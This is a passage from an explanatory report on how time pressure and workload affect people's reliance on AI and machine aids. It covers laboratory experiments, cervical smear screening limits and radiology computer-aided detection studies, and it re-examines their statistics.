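| After a first answer | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
| Before, after or never, at random | 50% → 44% | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 |
| Never | – | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |

With a time limit, over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points among people who always saw the recommendation first (p = 0.008), which is the clearest evidence in these experiments that hurrying people makes them adopt more of a machine's mistakes. Over-reliance fell slightly in the group that received a random mixture of arrangements.

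The same table shows why rushed people might be right to rely on the AI. Under the timer, people with no AI lost 15 points of accuracy, while those who saw its recommendation first lost only three. If an inferior medicine counts as half right, the AI's accuracy was 70%, compared with 51% for rushed people working alone. The measure of over-reliance is also rather strict, because it would include someone who checked that the recommended medicine worked but did not look for a better one.

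Over-reliance in the first half of the session predicted over-reliance in the second. Among participants under time pressure who received a mixture of arrangements, Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at those who relied on the AI most. On difficult puzzles, these people were right 55% of the time when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. This exploratory analysis of a small group suggests that requiring people to answer first helps most where the bias is greatest, although it also takes more time, which rushed reviewers lack.

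Deadlines can reduce reliance on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues in which participants always answered once before they saw the AI's advice. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, and less time to reconsider usually lowered it. A deadline may favour whichever answer takes less effort. Someone who has already answered must do extra work to take up the advice, so she keeps her own answer if time runs out. If the advice comes first, accepting it is the quickest way to finish.

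In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. They judged eight reviews for a bonus of $0.50 per correct answer, eight with the same bonus and a penalty of $0.80 per wrong answer, and eight in which they earned the bonus only by answering correctly within 30 seconds. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews.

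Final accuracy fell under the time limit. Haduong and Smith also measured how often people with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice, and how often people with a right first answer kept it when the advice was wrong. Both rates fell under the time limit among participants who saw an explanation with the advice. This suggests that rushed people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith instead interpret it as greater reliance on the AI, but greater reliance should have led people to take more of its good advice. Moreover, the type of pressure predicted accuracy in the statistical models but did not predict either measure of reliance.

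Without a time limit, people took about 30 seconds per review, so the 30-second limit should not have been a serious obstacle. Yet with the limit, they took only 20 seconds. One participant recalled of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

The threat of losing money, by contrast, made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The extra time may have made little difference because people have no good way of checking whether a review is fake. They can spot fake reviews only about 55% of the time.

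### Military decisions

Tasks modelled on military work produced equally varied results. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants caught fewer of the aid's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. This result measures a reviewer's detection rate directly, and the drop under time pressure was expected.

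Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people who matched missiles to missions under time requirements that tightened toward the end. Under pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how participants solved the problem. Using the automation more often does not necessarily mean accepting its answers without checking, since a planner might ask the software for several plans and examine each one.

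Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers act as drone operators and gave them either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some blocks, an AI system gave a recommendation after they had read the scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of the cases where it clearly was not, and 60% of the morally difficult cases. Salatino and colleagues had predicted that time pressure would increase reliance on the AI and so influence these decisions, but the type of case is the only factor they report as significantly affecting the share of attacks.

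This does not rule out automation bias, because Salatino and colleagues report the share of attacks, not how often participants followed wrong advice. The total could stay stable even if individual decisions changed in both directions. Participants did feel less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average ratings fell from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4 seconds. The AI's involvement made a bigger difference, lowering ratings from 75 to 69. Salatino and colleagues treat the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that it may lead to over-reliance. Among Skitka's students, those who thought the aid relieved them of responsibility did make more errors, but a drop of two points on a 200-point scale is weak evidence that the officers were checking less.

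### Longer tasks with language models

A language model can give a reviewer several paragraphs to check instead of a single answer, and deadlines for this work are minutes or hours long. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused if lawsuits against it were dropped. The documents, which included a leaked company estimate, a campaign pamphlet and a government brochure, varied in relevance and trustworthiness.

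Some participants could use a chatbot throughout. Others had it only for the first third of the time, only for the last third, or not at all. The researchers scored the essays mainly by counting valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about the documents' trustworthiness. They deducted points for fabrications and other faults.

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot only at the start averaged 3.80 points and people who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those without it. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays than people who had the chatbot from the start, although this difference was only a trend. The interaction between the time available and the timing of access was significant (p < 0.001).

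This supports the favourable half of Rice and colleagues' result, since the machine helped people most when they had the least time. It doesn't test the unfavourable half, because participants had no machine errors to adopt or catch. The chatbot answered from the same seven documents, and Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests in which it misrepresented them.

In the experiment, having 30 minutes rather than 10 greatly improved participants' memory of the documents if they had started without the chatbot, but not if they had used it from the start. Those who began with the chatbot may have spent the extra 20 minutes on something other than reading the sources. People who do not know the sources will have trouble noticing errors in a summary of them. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between conditions, so they may not have realised that anything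 was missing.

Evidence about verification itself is more limited. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) draws on accounts from people who used AI tools at hackathons, where teams build software against a short deadline. Even participants who had planned a routine for checking the AI's output could not always follow it. Checking competed for time with building, debugging and preparing a presentation, and it appeared to be among the first tasks dropped. Some participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the output, a problem that more time would not necessarily have solved. The paper relies on participants' own explanations for skipping checks and has no comparison group without a deadline.

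### From a countdown to a working day

Pathologists rarely have a countdown on each slide. *Stuck on Suggestions* points out that their time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, which lets them spend less time on one case and more on another. Suppose nine images need 5 seconds each and a tenth needs 40. A ten-second countdown on each image makes it impossible to examine the tenth properly. A pathologist with 100 seconds for the whole set could examine every image properly, because together they need only 85. In this respect, experiments with a countdown may overstate the harm done by a busy day.

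These experiments may understate the effect of time pressure at work. Swaroop and colleagues found that people kept up a fast pace after the timer had gone, and Haduong and Smith found that people worked faster than their limit required. If professionals react in the same way, a rushed hour could shorten their checks in a quieter one, and a target could reduce checking time by more than the target itself requires. The sessions were also too short to make anyone seriously tired. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment had a 20-minute session, and Haduong and Smith's study took about half an hour, whereas a radiologist reading scans faster to clear a backlog may have to keep up that pace for a whole shift.

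The aids in these experiments also made more errors than most organisations would accept. The luggage aid in the mouse-search experiment was wrong about 15% of images, the puzzle AI gave a wrong or inferior answer 40% of the time, and the hotel-review AI was wrong half the time. Participants therefore had regular reminders that the advice could be bad. A professional whose software has been right on the last hundred cases gets no such reminder, and the prevalence effect suggests that she would miss a larger share of the few errors that remain. Time limits might cause more harm with such software than they did in the laboratory. They might also cause less, because advice that accurate is often worth following when there is no time to check it.

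## Cervical smear screening with a machine aid and faster targets

Unlike participants in the short experiments, screeners in cervical screening laboratories work with a machine aid all day, on real patients' samples, and often with an expected daily output. In a smear test, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A screener, called a cytotechnologist in the United States, examines the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer, though most slides are normal.

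### Twenty-two fields out of 120

The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2003, scans the slide and selects 22 fields of view, the small areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. A motorised microscope then takes the screener to each field. If she finds nothing abnormal, she can report the slide as negative. If she finds any abnormality, she must review the full slide manually. According to the manufacturer's label, Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*, a full manual review covers about 120 fields, which is more than five times as many as the system selects.

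The machine offers no diagnosis, so a screener cannot make a commission error by accepting a wrong one. She makes an omission error if she looks only at the 22 fields the machine selects and the abnormal cells lie elsewhere. Overlooking abnormal cells inside a selected field is not automation bias, because she is failing to use the machine's help. The selection is usually good enough. Hologic had a screener examine only the selected fields on 33 slides with cancerous cells, and the screener found abnormal cells on every slide.

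### A faster pace at an Indianapolis laboratory

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested how fast screeners could work with this system before their accuracy fell. Three screeners in Indianapolis, with 2.5, 7.5 and 18.5 years of experience, examined 9,667 slides over eight weeks. The laboratory freed them from all other duties, including their usual checks of patients' records.

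For three weeks, the screeners worked at their normal speed. For the next three, they worked as fast as they could while still feeling that their work was safe. For the last two, each had a target about 15% above their own average in the second phase. The researchers stressed that this was an expectation, not a quota, and set no minimum number of slides. Other screeners in the laboratory re-examined every slide.

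| | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides with a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The researchers calculated the false-negative fraction by dividing the number of abnormal slides that the three screeners had passed as negative and their colleagues had caught by the number of abnormal slides. There were 11 such misses in the first phase and 21 in the last (p = 0.08).

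In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had saved time by no longer glancing beyond the edges of the 22 fields, which they normally did and the laboratory encouraged. They treated some subtle changes as normal when they would once have done a full review. They stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues, and two of them used a timer to keep pace. They set themselves a quota, though nobody had imposed one, and stuck to it. They came to see getting through slides as their main task and felt guilty about thinking less about the patients. Sometimes they could not tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They believed they could not keep up such speeds routinely.

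The screeners had enough time to meet the target. In the last phase, they ran out of slides before their shifts ended. They could have spent longer on each slide but hurried anyway, much as participants in Haduong and Smith's experiment worked faster than their time limit required.

Most of the screeners' gain in speed must have come from looking faster, although in their discussion Elsheikh and colleagues attribute it mainly to fewer full reviews. The screeners did five fewer full reviews per 100 slides. Even if each review took ten minutes, that would save only half a minute per slide, and the screeners saved 1.3 minutes.

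The kind of error the target caused depends on where screeners saved time. Skipping the glance beyond the fields makes omission errors more likely, while rushing through the fields makes screeners miss what the machine is showing them. Elsheikh and colleagues think most of the errors happened within the fields. They cite a trial by Roberts and colleagues in which most of the missed slides had abnormal cells in at least one of the 22 fields. If Elsheikh and colleagues are right, the faster pace did more to stop screeners from using the machine's help than to make them depend on it too much.

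### How far the numbers support the result

Elsheikh and colleagues report that the fall in abnormal findings was highly significant (p < 0.001), but their own counts do not support this. Their summary table lists 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107 in the last phase, which is 9.7% and not 8.3%. In another table, the three screeners' abnormal slides for that phase add up to 267, or 8.6%. The printed 8.3% would fit 300 abnormal slides out of about 3,600, but the screeners examined only 3,107. Repeating the chi-square test on each version gives these results:

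| Abnormal slides in the last phase | Share | p-value, compared with 291 of 2,795 in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 3,107 | 9.7% | 0.33 |
| 267 of 3,107 | 8.6% | 0.02 |
| 300 of about 3,600 | 8.3% | 0.004 |

None of these p-values is below 0.001, and the first gives no clear evidence of a fall. The other counts do not settle which version is right. Three of the abnormality categories alone total 268 slides, one more than the supposed total of 267, which favours the figure of 300. But the total of 3,107 slides agrees with the count for each screener and with the study's overall total of 9,667.

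The drop in full reviews is much better supported, since a recalculation from the published percentages still gives p < 0.001. The study is therefore stronger evidence for a drop in checking than for a drop in detection.

The rise in the false-negative fraction is the most direct sign of harm, but it is based on 32 missed slides in total. Elsheikh and colleagues also report a stronger result (p < 0.01), which they got by tripling the number of misses because an earlier study had found that rescreening catches only about 30% of missed cases. This is a sensible way to estimate the size of the problem. If the 11 and 21 known misses represent about 37 and 70 real ones, the screeners' detection rate fell from about 89% to about 80%. But tripling the counts cannot strengthen the evidence, because the test then counts estimated misses as observed ones.

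Gill (2012), in a comment to a federal advisory committee on laboratories, also warned that a false-negative proportion of 5% does not mean screeners catch 95% of abnormal slides unless the second check catches everything they missed.

A lower abnormal rate also doesn't necessarily mean that screeners missed disease. Nearly all of the decline was in "atypical squamous cells", a category for cells that look unusual but not clearly precancerous. Laboratories test these samples for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. The share that tested positive rose from 48% to 59%, which Elsheikh and colleagues attribute to screeners now wanting stronger evidence before calling a slide atypical.

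But the screeners found 89 HPV-positive atypical slides in the first phase and 102 in the last, or 3.2% and 3.3% of all slides. (The 3.3% would be 2.8% with 3,600 slides as the base.) The slides they stopped reporting were mostly HPV-negative and so less likely to matter. They also reported 24 high-grade lesions, the more dangerous abnormalities, in each phase. The fall in abnormal findings may therefore overstate the harm to patients, though the extra misses that colleagues found suggest some harm.

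There were only three screeners, so one person could strongly affect the average. The share of abnormal slides fell from 11.7% to 8.5% for the fastest screener, who was also the most experienced, and from 9.7% to 8.6% for the other two combined, a drop that could easily be chance. No comparison group worked at a steady pace over the same eight weeks, so fatigue or a different mix of patients could account for some of the change. The screeners also knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful.

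No one in the Indianapolis study screened without the machine at both speeds, as a test of automation bias would require. Unaided screeners also get worse with volume. *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw and Elsheikh, 2011) concluded that the sensitivity of manual screening for some types of slide begins to fall at as few as 30 slides a day. The Indianapolis study therefore shows what a target can do to people who use a machine aid, but not that the aid made the target more harmful.

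### Levi's study and Renshaw's workload ranges

Levi and colleagues repeated the design at another laboratory with a different machine, the FocalPoint GS, which selects ten fields per slide. Three screeners increased their pace over six weeks. Elsheikh, a co-author of that study, gave its results in a presentation:

| | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.5 | 3.7 |
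| Slides with a full review | 38% | 19% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| False-negative fraction | 1% | 6.9% |

The presentation lists the last of these changes as an increase of 60%, although a rise from 1% to 6.9% is almost sevenfold. The figure is also not comparable with the one from Indianapolis, because Levi and colleagues counted only misses of low-grade lesions or worse. Still, full reviews halved, and abnormal findings fell more than in Indianapolis. A similar result with another machine makes it less likely that the Indianapolis findings were a fluke, but the doubts about the design remain because Levi's study also had three screeners and put the fastest pace last.

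Andrew Renshaw, a pathologist who worked on the Indianapolis study, and his colleagues looked for the same pattern across published comparisons of manual and ThinPrep-assisted screening. They identified three workload ranges, which Elsheikh (2015) describes. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, screeners consistently found more high-grade lesions with the machine than without it. Above 103, the machine no longer helped them find more. The ranges come from comparing laboratories that also differ in their patients and staff, so the boundary at 103 is less precise than it looks.

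In their 2011 review, Renshaw and Elsheikh propose a measure that also accounts for how many abnormal slides a screener sees:

adjusted workload = slides per day × share of slides that are abnormal

By one estimate, sensitivity with the ThinPrep machine begins to fall at an adjusted workload of about 7, which means 70 slides a day if 10% are abnormal, or 140 if 5% are. Adjusting for the share of abnormal slides makes sense if they take up most of a screener's time. But the prevalence effect suggests that people miss a larger share of abnormal slides when these are rare, which is when the formula allows the most slides. Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, raised this concern about HPV vaccination, which will make disease rarer. He also pointed out that nobody had published a prospective test of the measure or evaluated it at very high workloads.

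Speed affects some screeners more than others. *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* (Lane, 2011) describes another study by Elsheikh and colleagues that followed four screeners for eight months. Two found significantly fewer abnormal slides in the afternoon, when they also worked faster, while the other two showed no such decline.

### Where the 200-slide limit came from

The United States has limited screeners' workload by law since the early 1990s. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by false-negative smear tests, some from laboratories where screeners examined 200 or more slides a day. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the next year, and the regulations that followed set a maximum of 100 slides in 24 hours. Birdsong notes that no robust data supported the number, though a limit was clearly necessary.

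When the FDA approved the ThinPrep system in 2003, it allowed up to 200 slides a day. That limit drew on a trial with eight screeners at four laboratories. Hologic's label gives the average hours that they screened each day and the number of slides they would have examined in eight hours at the same speed. Multiplying the two shows roughly how many slides they actually got through:

| Laboratory | Hours per day | Slides per day, extrapolated to 8 hours | Slides per day, actual (calculated) |
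|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 153 | 115 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 109 | 106 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 204 | 115 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 138 | 88 |

No laboratory averaged close to 200 slides in a real day. The only laboratory where people screened for almost eight hours had the lowest hourly speed. The trial's highest figure, 320 slides, was extrapolated from one screener's fastest day. Elsheikh and colleagues object that such extrapolation ignores fatigue and breaks, and the afternoon decline in two of the four screeners provides some support for this objection.

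The trial is nevertheless evidence against a simple link between speed and misses. Screeners worked faster with the machine, yet their sensitivity to abnormal slides of any kind rose from 75.6% to 82.0%. At the fastest laboratory it rose by 13.6 percentage points. A machine that does part of the searching can save time without reducing accuracy. The doubtful assumption was that people could keep up the pace of a four-hour session for eight hours.

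Elsheikh also calculated how much time a screener would have for each field at 200 slides in eight hours. The screener has 144 seconds per slide. Handling and aligning the slide takes about 48 seconds and computer records take 43, which leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each. At 100 slides a day, she would have almost nine seconds per field.

### Counting slides as 0.5, 1 or 1.5

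The 200-slide limit left laboratories unsure how to count a slide that a screener had examined with the machine and then reviewed in full. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, reports that even inspectors counted such slides differently. In July 2010 the FDA specified that a slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the machine's fields, as 1 if she reviews it by hand without the machine, and as 1.5 if she does both. The total may not exceed 100.

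Suppose a screener examines 100 slides with the machine and gives 20 of them a full review. The other 80 count as 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the 20 count as 20 × 1.5 = 30, so her total is 70. In general, for N slides of which a share f get a full review,

count = N × (0.5 + f)

She could therefore legally examine up to 142 slides in an eight-hour day, or 200 if she never did a full review.

The formula gives a count of 66 for an average day in the first phase of the Indianapolis study and 83 for an average day in the last. The legal maximum falls in proportion when someone screens for less than eight hours. Screeners averaged 6.7 hours in the last phase, which would give them a limit of 84, so the pace they found unbearable would have been just within the law.

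In 2011, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh and including Renshaw, recommended stricter limits. It advised that a laboratory's screeners should average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count and that nobody should screen smears for more than seven hours a day. Most of the major professional societies in the field endorsed the recommendations. But the same small group of researchers had produced much of the evidence, and the two studies that deliberately increased workload involved six screeners in total.

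The task force also recommended fully reviewing at least 15% of slides, or twice the percentage that are abnormal, whichever is greater. Without this minimum, a limit on the count gives people an incentive to skip full reviews, because they can then examine more slides. At a count of 70, someone who fully reviews 20% of slides can examine 100, while someone who fully reviews 3%, as one Irish laboratory did, can examine 132.

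But screeners who miss more abnormal slides have to do fewer full reviews, because the minimum falls with their abnormal rate. In the last phase in Indianapolis, the minimum would have been between 17% and 19%, depending on which count is right, and the screeners would have met it with 20.1%.

Some people in the field thought the existing rules were already too rigid. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the argument for counting a fully reviewed slide as 1 rather than 1.5 had merit, since the screener already has an impression of it from the fields the machine selected. He also knew directors who believed some screeners do better at higher volumes because they get into a rhythm. Roberson (2012) pointed out that the 100-slide rule predates automated screening and asked regulators for more flexibility.

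### A legal maximum and an employer's expectation

The current US federal regulation (eCFR) describes 100 slides as an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on the screener's accuracy and reassess it at least every six months. The laboratory must also recheck at least 10% of the slides that screeners call negative.

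The maximum seems to have become the default limit. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit of 100 slides a day, though they did not necessarily examine that many. In a survey of 31 laboratories that Elsheikh cites, every hospital laboratory averaged 100 or fewer slides a day with a machine aid, and 88% of the others averaged 120 or fewer, counting each slide as one. But the survey included few large commercial laboratories, where pressure for output is likely to be greatest.

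The law forbids an employer to use the maximum as a target, but it leaves room for other targets. Elsheikh writes that some laboratories set productivity "expectations", which are not usually considered illegal because they vary by individual and do not require a minimum number of slides each day. This legal distinction made little difference to the screeners in Indianapolis, who treated such an expectation as a quota even though the researchers who set it told them it was not one. Staff would probably be even more likely to do so if the expectation came from an employer who controls their pay and promotion.

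A daily cap on slides also does little to stop screeners from rushing. Ann Moriarty, a cytopathologist, told Paxton of rumours that some employers had responded to the first machine by telling screeners to finish 200 slides before they could go home. Such an order could comply with the limit if the work took at least eight hours. Enforcement depends on accurate records of hours as well as slides, and Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners going over the limit.

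### Limits for AI-based screening

MLO's *Hologic announces FDA-cleared digital cytology system* (2024) reported that Hologic announced FDA clearance for a successor in February 2024. The Genius Digital Diagnostics System photographs the whole slide, and an AI algorithm selects images of suspicious cells. The screener views these in an on-screen gallery beside an image of the slide. Hologic's *Genius Cervical AI* describes the system as the first and only digital cytology system with FDA clearance.

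The counting rule stayed almost the same. Hologic's instructions, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), count a case reviewed with the AI as 0.5 and add 1 for a full review of the glass slide. At 0.5 each, a screener may review up to 200 cases in no less than eight hours. She must look at every image in the gallery, because the images are not ordered by how suspicious they are.

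Federal law also allows states to be stricter. In New York, the limit is 80 smear slides a day, or up to 96 for a screener with a good record and the director's approval. A proposal in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) appears to raise the general limit to 100 and remove the option of individual increases. In Britain, a shortage of staff is part of the case for AI. IBMS's *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from a professional body for laboratory scientists, supports adopting AI and describes an ageing workforce with vacancies and sustained pressure on capacity.

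Hologic's trial of the new system appears to contradict the Indianapolis study. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* summarises results for 12 screeners whose median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. Time explained almost none of the variation in sensitivity (r² = 0.003). The fastest screener detected 92.3% of abnormal cases and correctly passed 93.8% of normal ones. The slowest detected 98.0% but passed only 72.6%.

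This comparison is between people who each chose their own pace. A skilled screener may be both quick and accurate, but a slower colleague who matched her speed might miss more. In Indianapolis and in Levi's study, by contrast, the same people worked at different speeds. The trial also could not show how well people stay alert when abnormal slides are rare, because 31% to 39% of its slides were abnormal, several times the usual share.

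The times from the trial also give a rough check on the new limit. At 200 cases in eight hours, a screener has 144 seconds per case, and 11 of the 12 screeners in the trial had a median time below that. But if computer records still take the 43 seconds that Elsheikh estimated for the older system, only 101 seconds remain for the images, even with no breaks. Half of the screeners had a median time above that.

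## Computer-aided detection and reading speed in radiology

A screener using the ThinPrep system may never look beyond the fields the machine selects. A radiologist sees the whole image, with marks or a score added by the software, so she can always check the software's output against the image. Few studies show how well radiologists do this under time pressure. Some researchers have given radiologists wrong output without rushing them, while others have studied reading speed and volume but not software errors.

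### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a scan that may be abnormal. In a British trial published in 2004, 50 readers judged 180 mammogram cases with and without the marks. The marks did not significantly change the readers' sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom they recalled for more tests.

The software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers in that trial, too few to show what happens when it fails. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore used 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer, on which the software had done much worse. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases with the software's marks and recalled surprisingly few of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers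 then showed them to 19 other readers without the marks.

| What the software had done | Cancers | Share recalled with the marks | Share recalled without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The last row suggests omission errors, because readers who had the software's marks recalled the unmarked cancers less than half as often as readers who did not. However, readers with the marks also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers from the 25-point gap on unmarked ones leaves about 16 points that the missing marks might explain.

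Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random. But 12 of the 20 readers who had the software's marks were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 who didn't, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain the result. Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see, but after the researchers removed six that experienced readers considered practically invisible, participants still recalled 33% of unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

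The readers had some reason to trust an unmarked image. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, the software had left only 7 to 13 cases unmarked, and one or two of those were cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, but nobody had warned the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten readers who later answered a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

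Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark might mislead a reader in two ways. The reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or may notice something odd and decide that it is harmless because the software did not mark it. Jovchevski and colleagues call the second the strong form of automation bias.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 mammography cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. On the 14 cancer cases in which the AI failed to mark the cancer, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

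The readers looked less closely at those cases. They fixed their gaze 6% less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47), and each fixation was 4% shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), but sensitivity fell by almost half. Many readers may therefore have seen the cancer and dismissed it, although they could also have failed to look at one small area without much change in the averages for the whole image.

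Even on normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share of correct decisions not to recall rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The tool gives every mark a suspicion score, and readers may have found a low score reassuring. On one normal mammogram with marks scored 10% and 35%, six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they worked alone, but two did so with the AI.

### Wrong scores and false findings

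Software that offers a conclusion can cause commission errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

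| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice affected more experienced radiologists much less, but even the very experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that made an image seem more suspicious than it was.

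Nobody rated the images without the AI, so the gap between the two columns does not measure the harm from bad advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, good suggestions would have added about 20 percentage points and bad ones would have taken away about 40. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that a simulated system cannot show how radiologists respond to one they use at work. It lists the error rate, 12 in 40, among its reasons for caution.

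In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of arteries, in brain scans from 20 cases, both with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false. Inexperienced readers rated those cases "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only three readers and ten cases, so the study cannot show that very experienced readers are immune to automation bias.

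The timing of the advice made little difference in an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before answering, and revised their answers toward it in 61 of 180 when they saw it afterward. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, cut both numbers by about half. Swaroop and colleagues also found only a small difference between the two orders when their puzzle-solvers had no timer, but a larger one when they had to hurry.

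### Reading scans at twice the normal speed

To test the effect of speed alone, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) first measured how long five radiologists normally took to report on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. The radiologists made major misses on 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed (p = 0.032).

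Four of the five radiologists did worse when they hurried. The experiment is small, however, and even if we treat every scan as independent, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* notes that the researchers called it a pilot study and recommended a larger one at several hospitals. The result is evidence that a large increase in speed makes radiologists miss more, but doubling someone's speed is a harsher test than most deadlines. The experiment also involved no software, so it is not evidence about automation bias.

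Larger studies of this kind are scarce. In a review described in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin found that many papers on speed and accuracy are based on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans.

### Errors on busy shifts

Studies of hospital records can cover far more scans than experiments can. The largest, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, examined 2.9 million scans that radiologists read remotely in 2015 and found 4,294 major errors. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 across all shifts.

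It is tempting to conclude that radiologists make more mistakes per scan when they are busy. But a shift with 100 scans has ten times as many chances to contain an error as a shift with 10. Shifts with errors will therefore be busier on average even if every scan carries exactly the same risk. For rare errors,

expected volume of shifts with an error ≈ μ + σ² / μ

where μ is the average number of scans per shift and σ is the standard deviation. In this study μ was 67.6 and σ was 60.24, which gives 67.6 + 60.24² / 67.6 ≈ 121. That is almost exactly the 119 that the researchers observed. The comparison therefore offers no evidence that a heavier workload raised the error rate per scan.

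The same study found that errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift. This would suggest that tired radiologists make more mistakes, provided they did not also read more scans in those hours.

In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate at a Large Academic Medical Center*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by calculating errors per scan. They used seven years of brain and spine scan records from a US hospital, where staff had found 643 errors.

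| Scans in the shift | Detected errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20–28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

The difference between the busiest and quietest groups is about one extra detected error in every 800 scans. In a separate four-group analysis, the rate reached 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90 scans but fell to 2.07 on shifts with 91 or more. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute that drop to the small number of shifts in the busiest group.

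Two of their percentages are wrong. They describe 3.03 as 226% higher than 1.34, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. They also estimate that limiting shifts to 19 scans could reduce errors by 57%, but a drop from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would be 43%.
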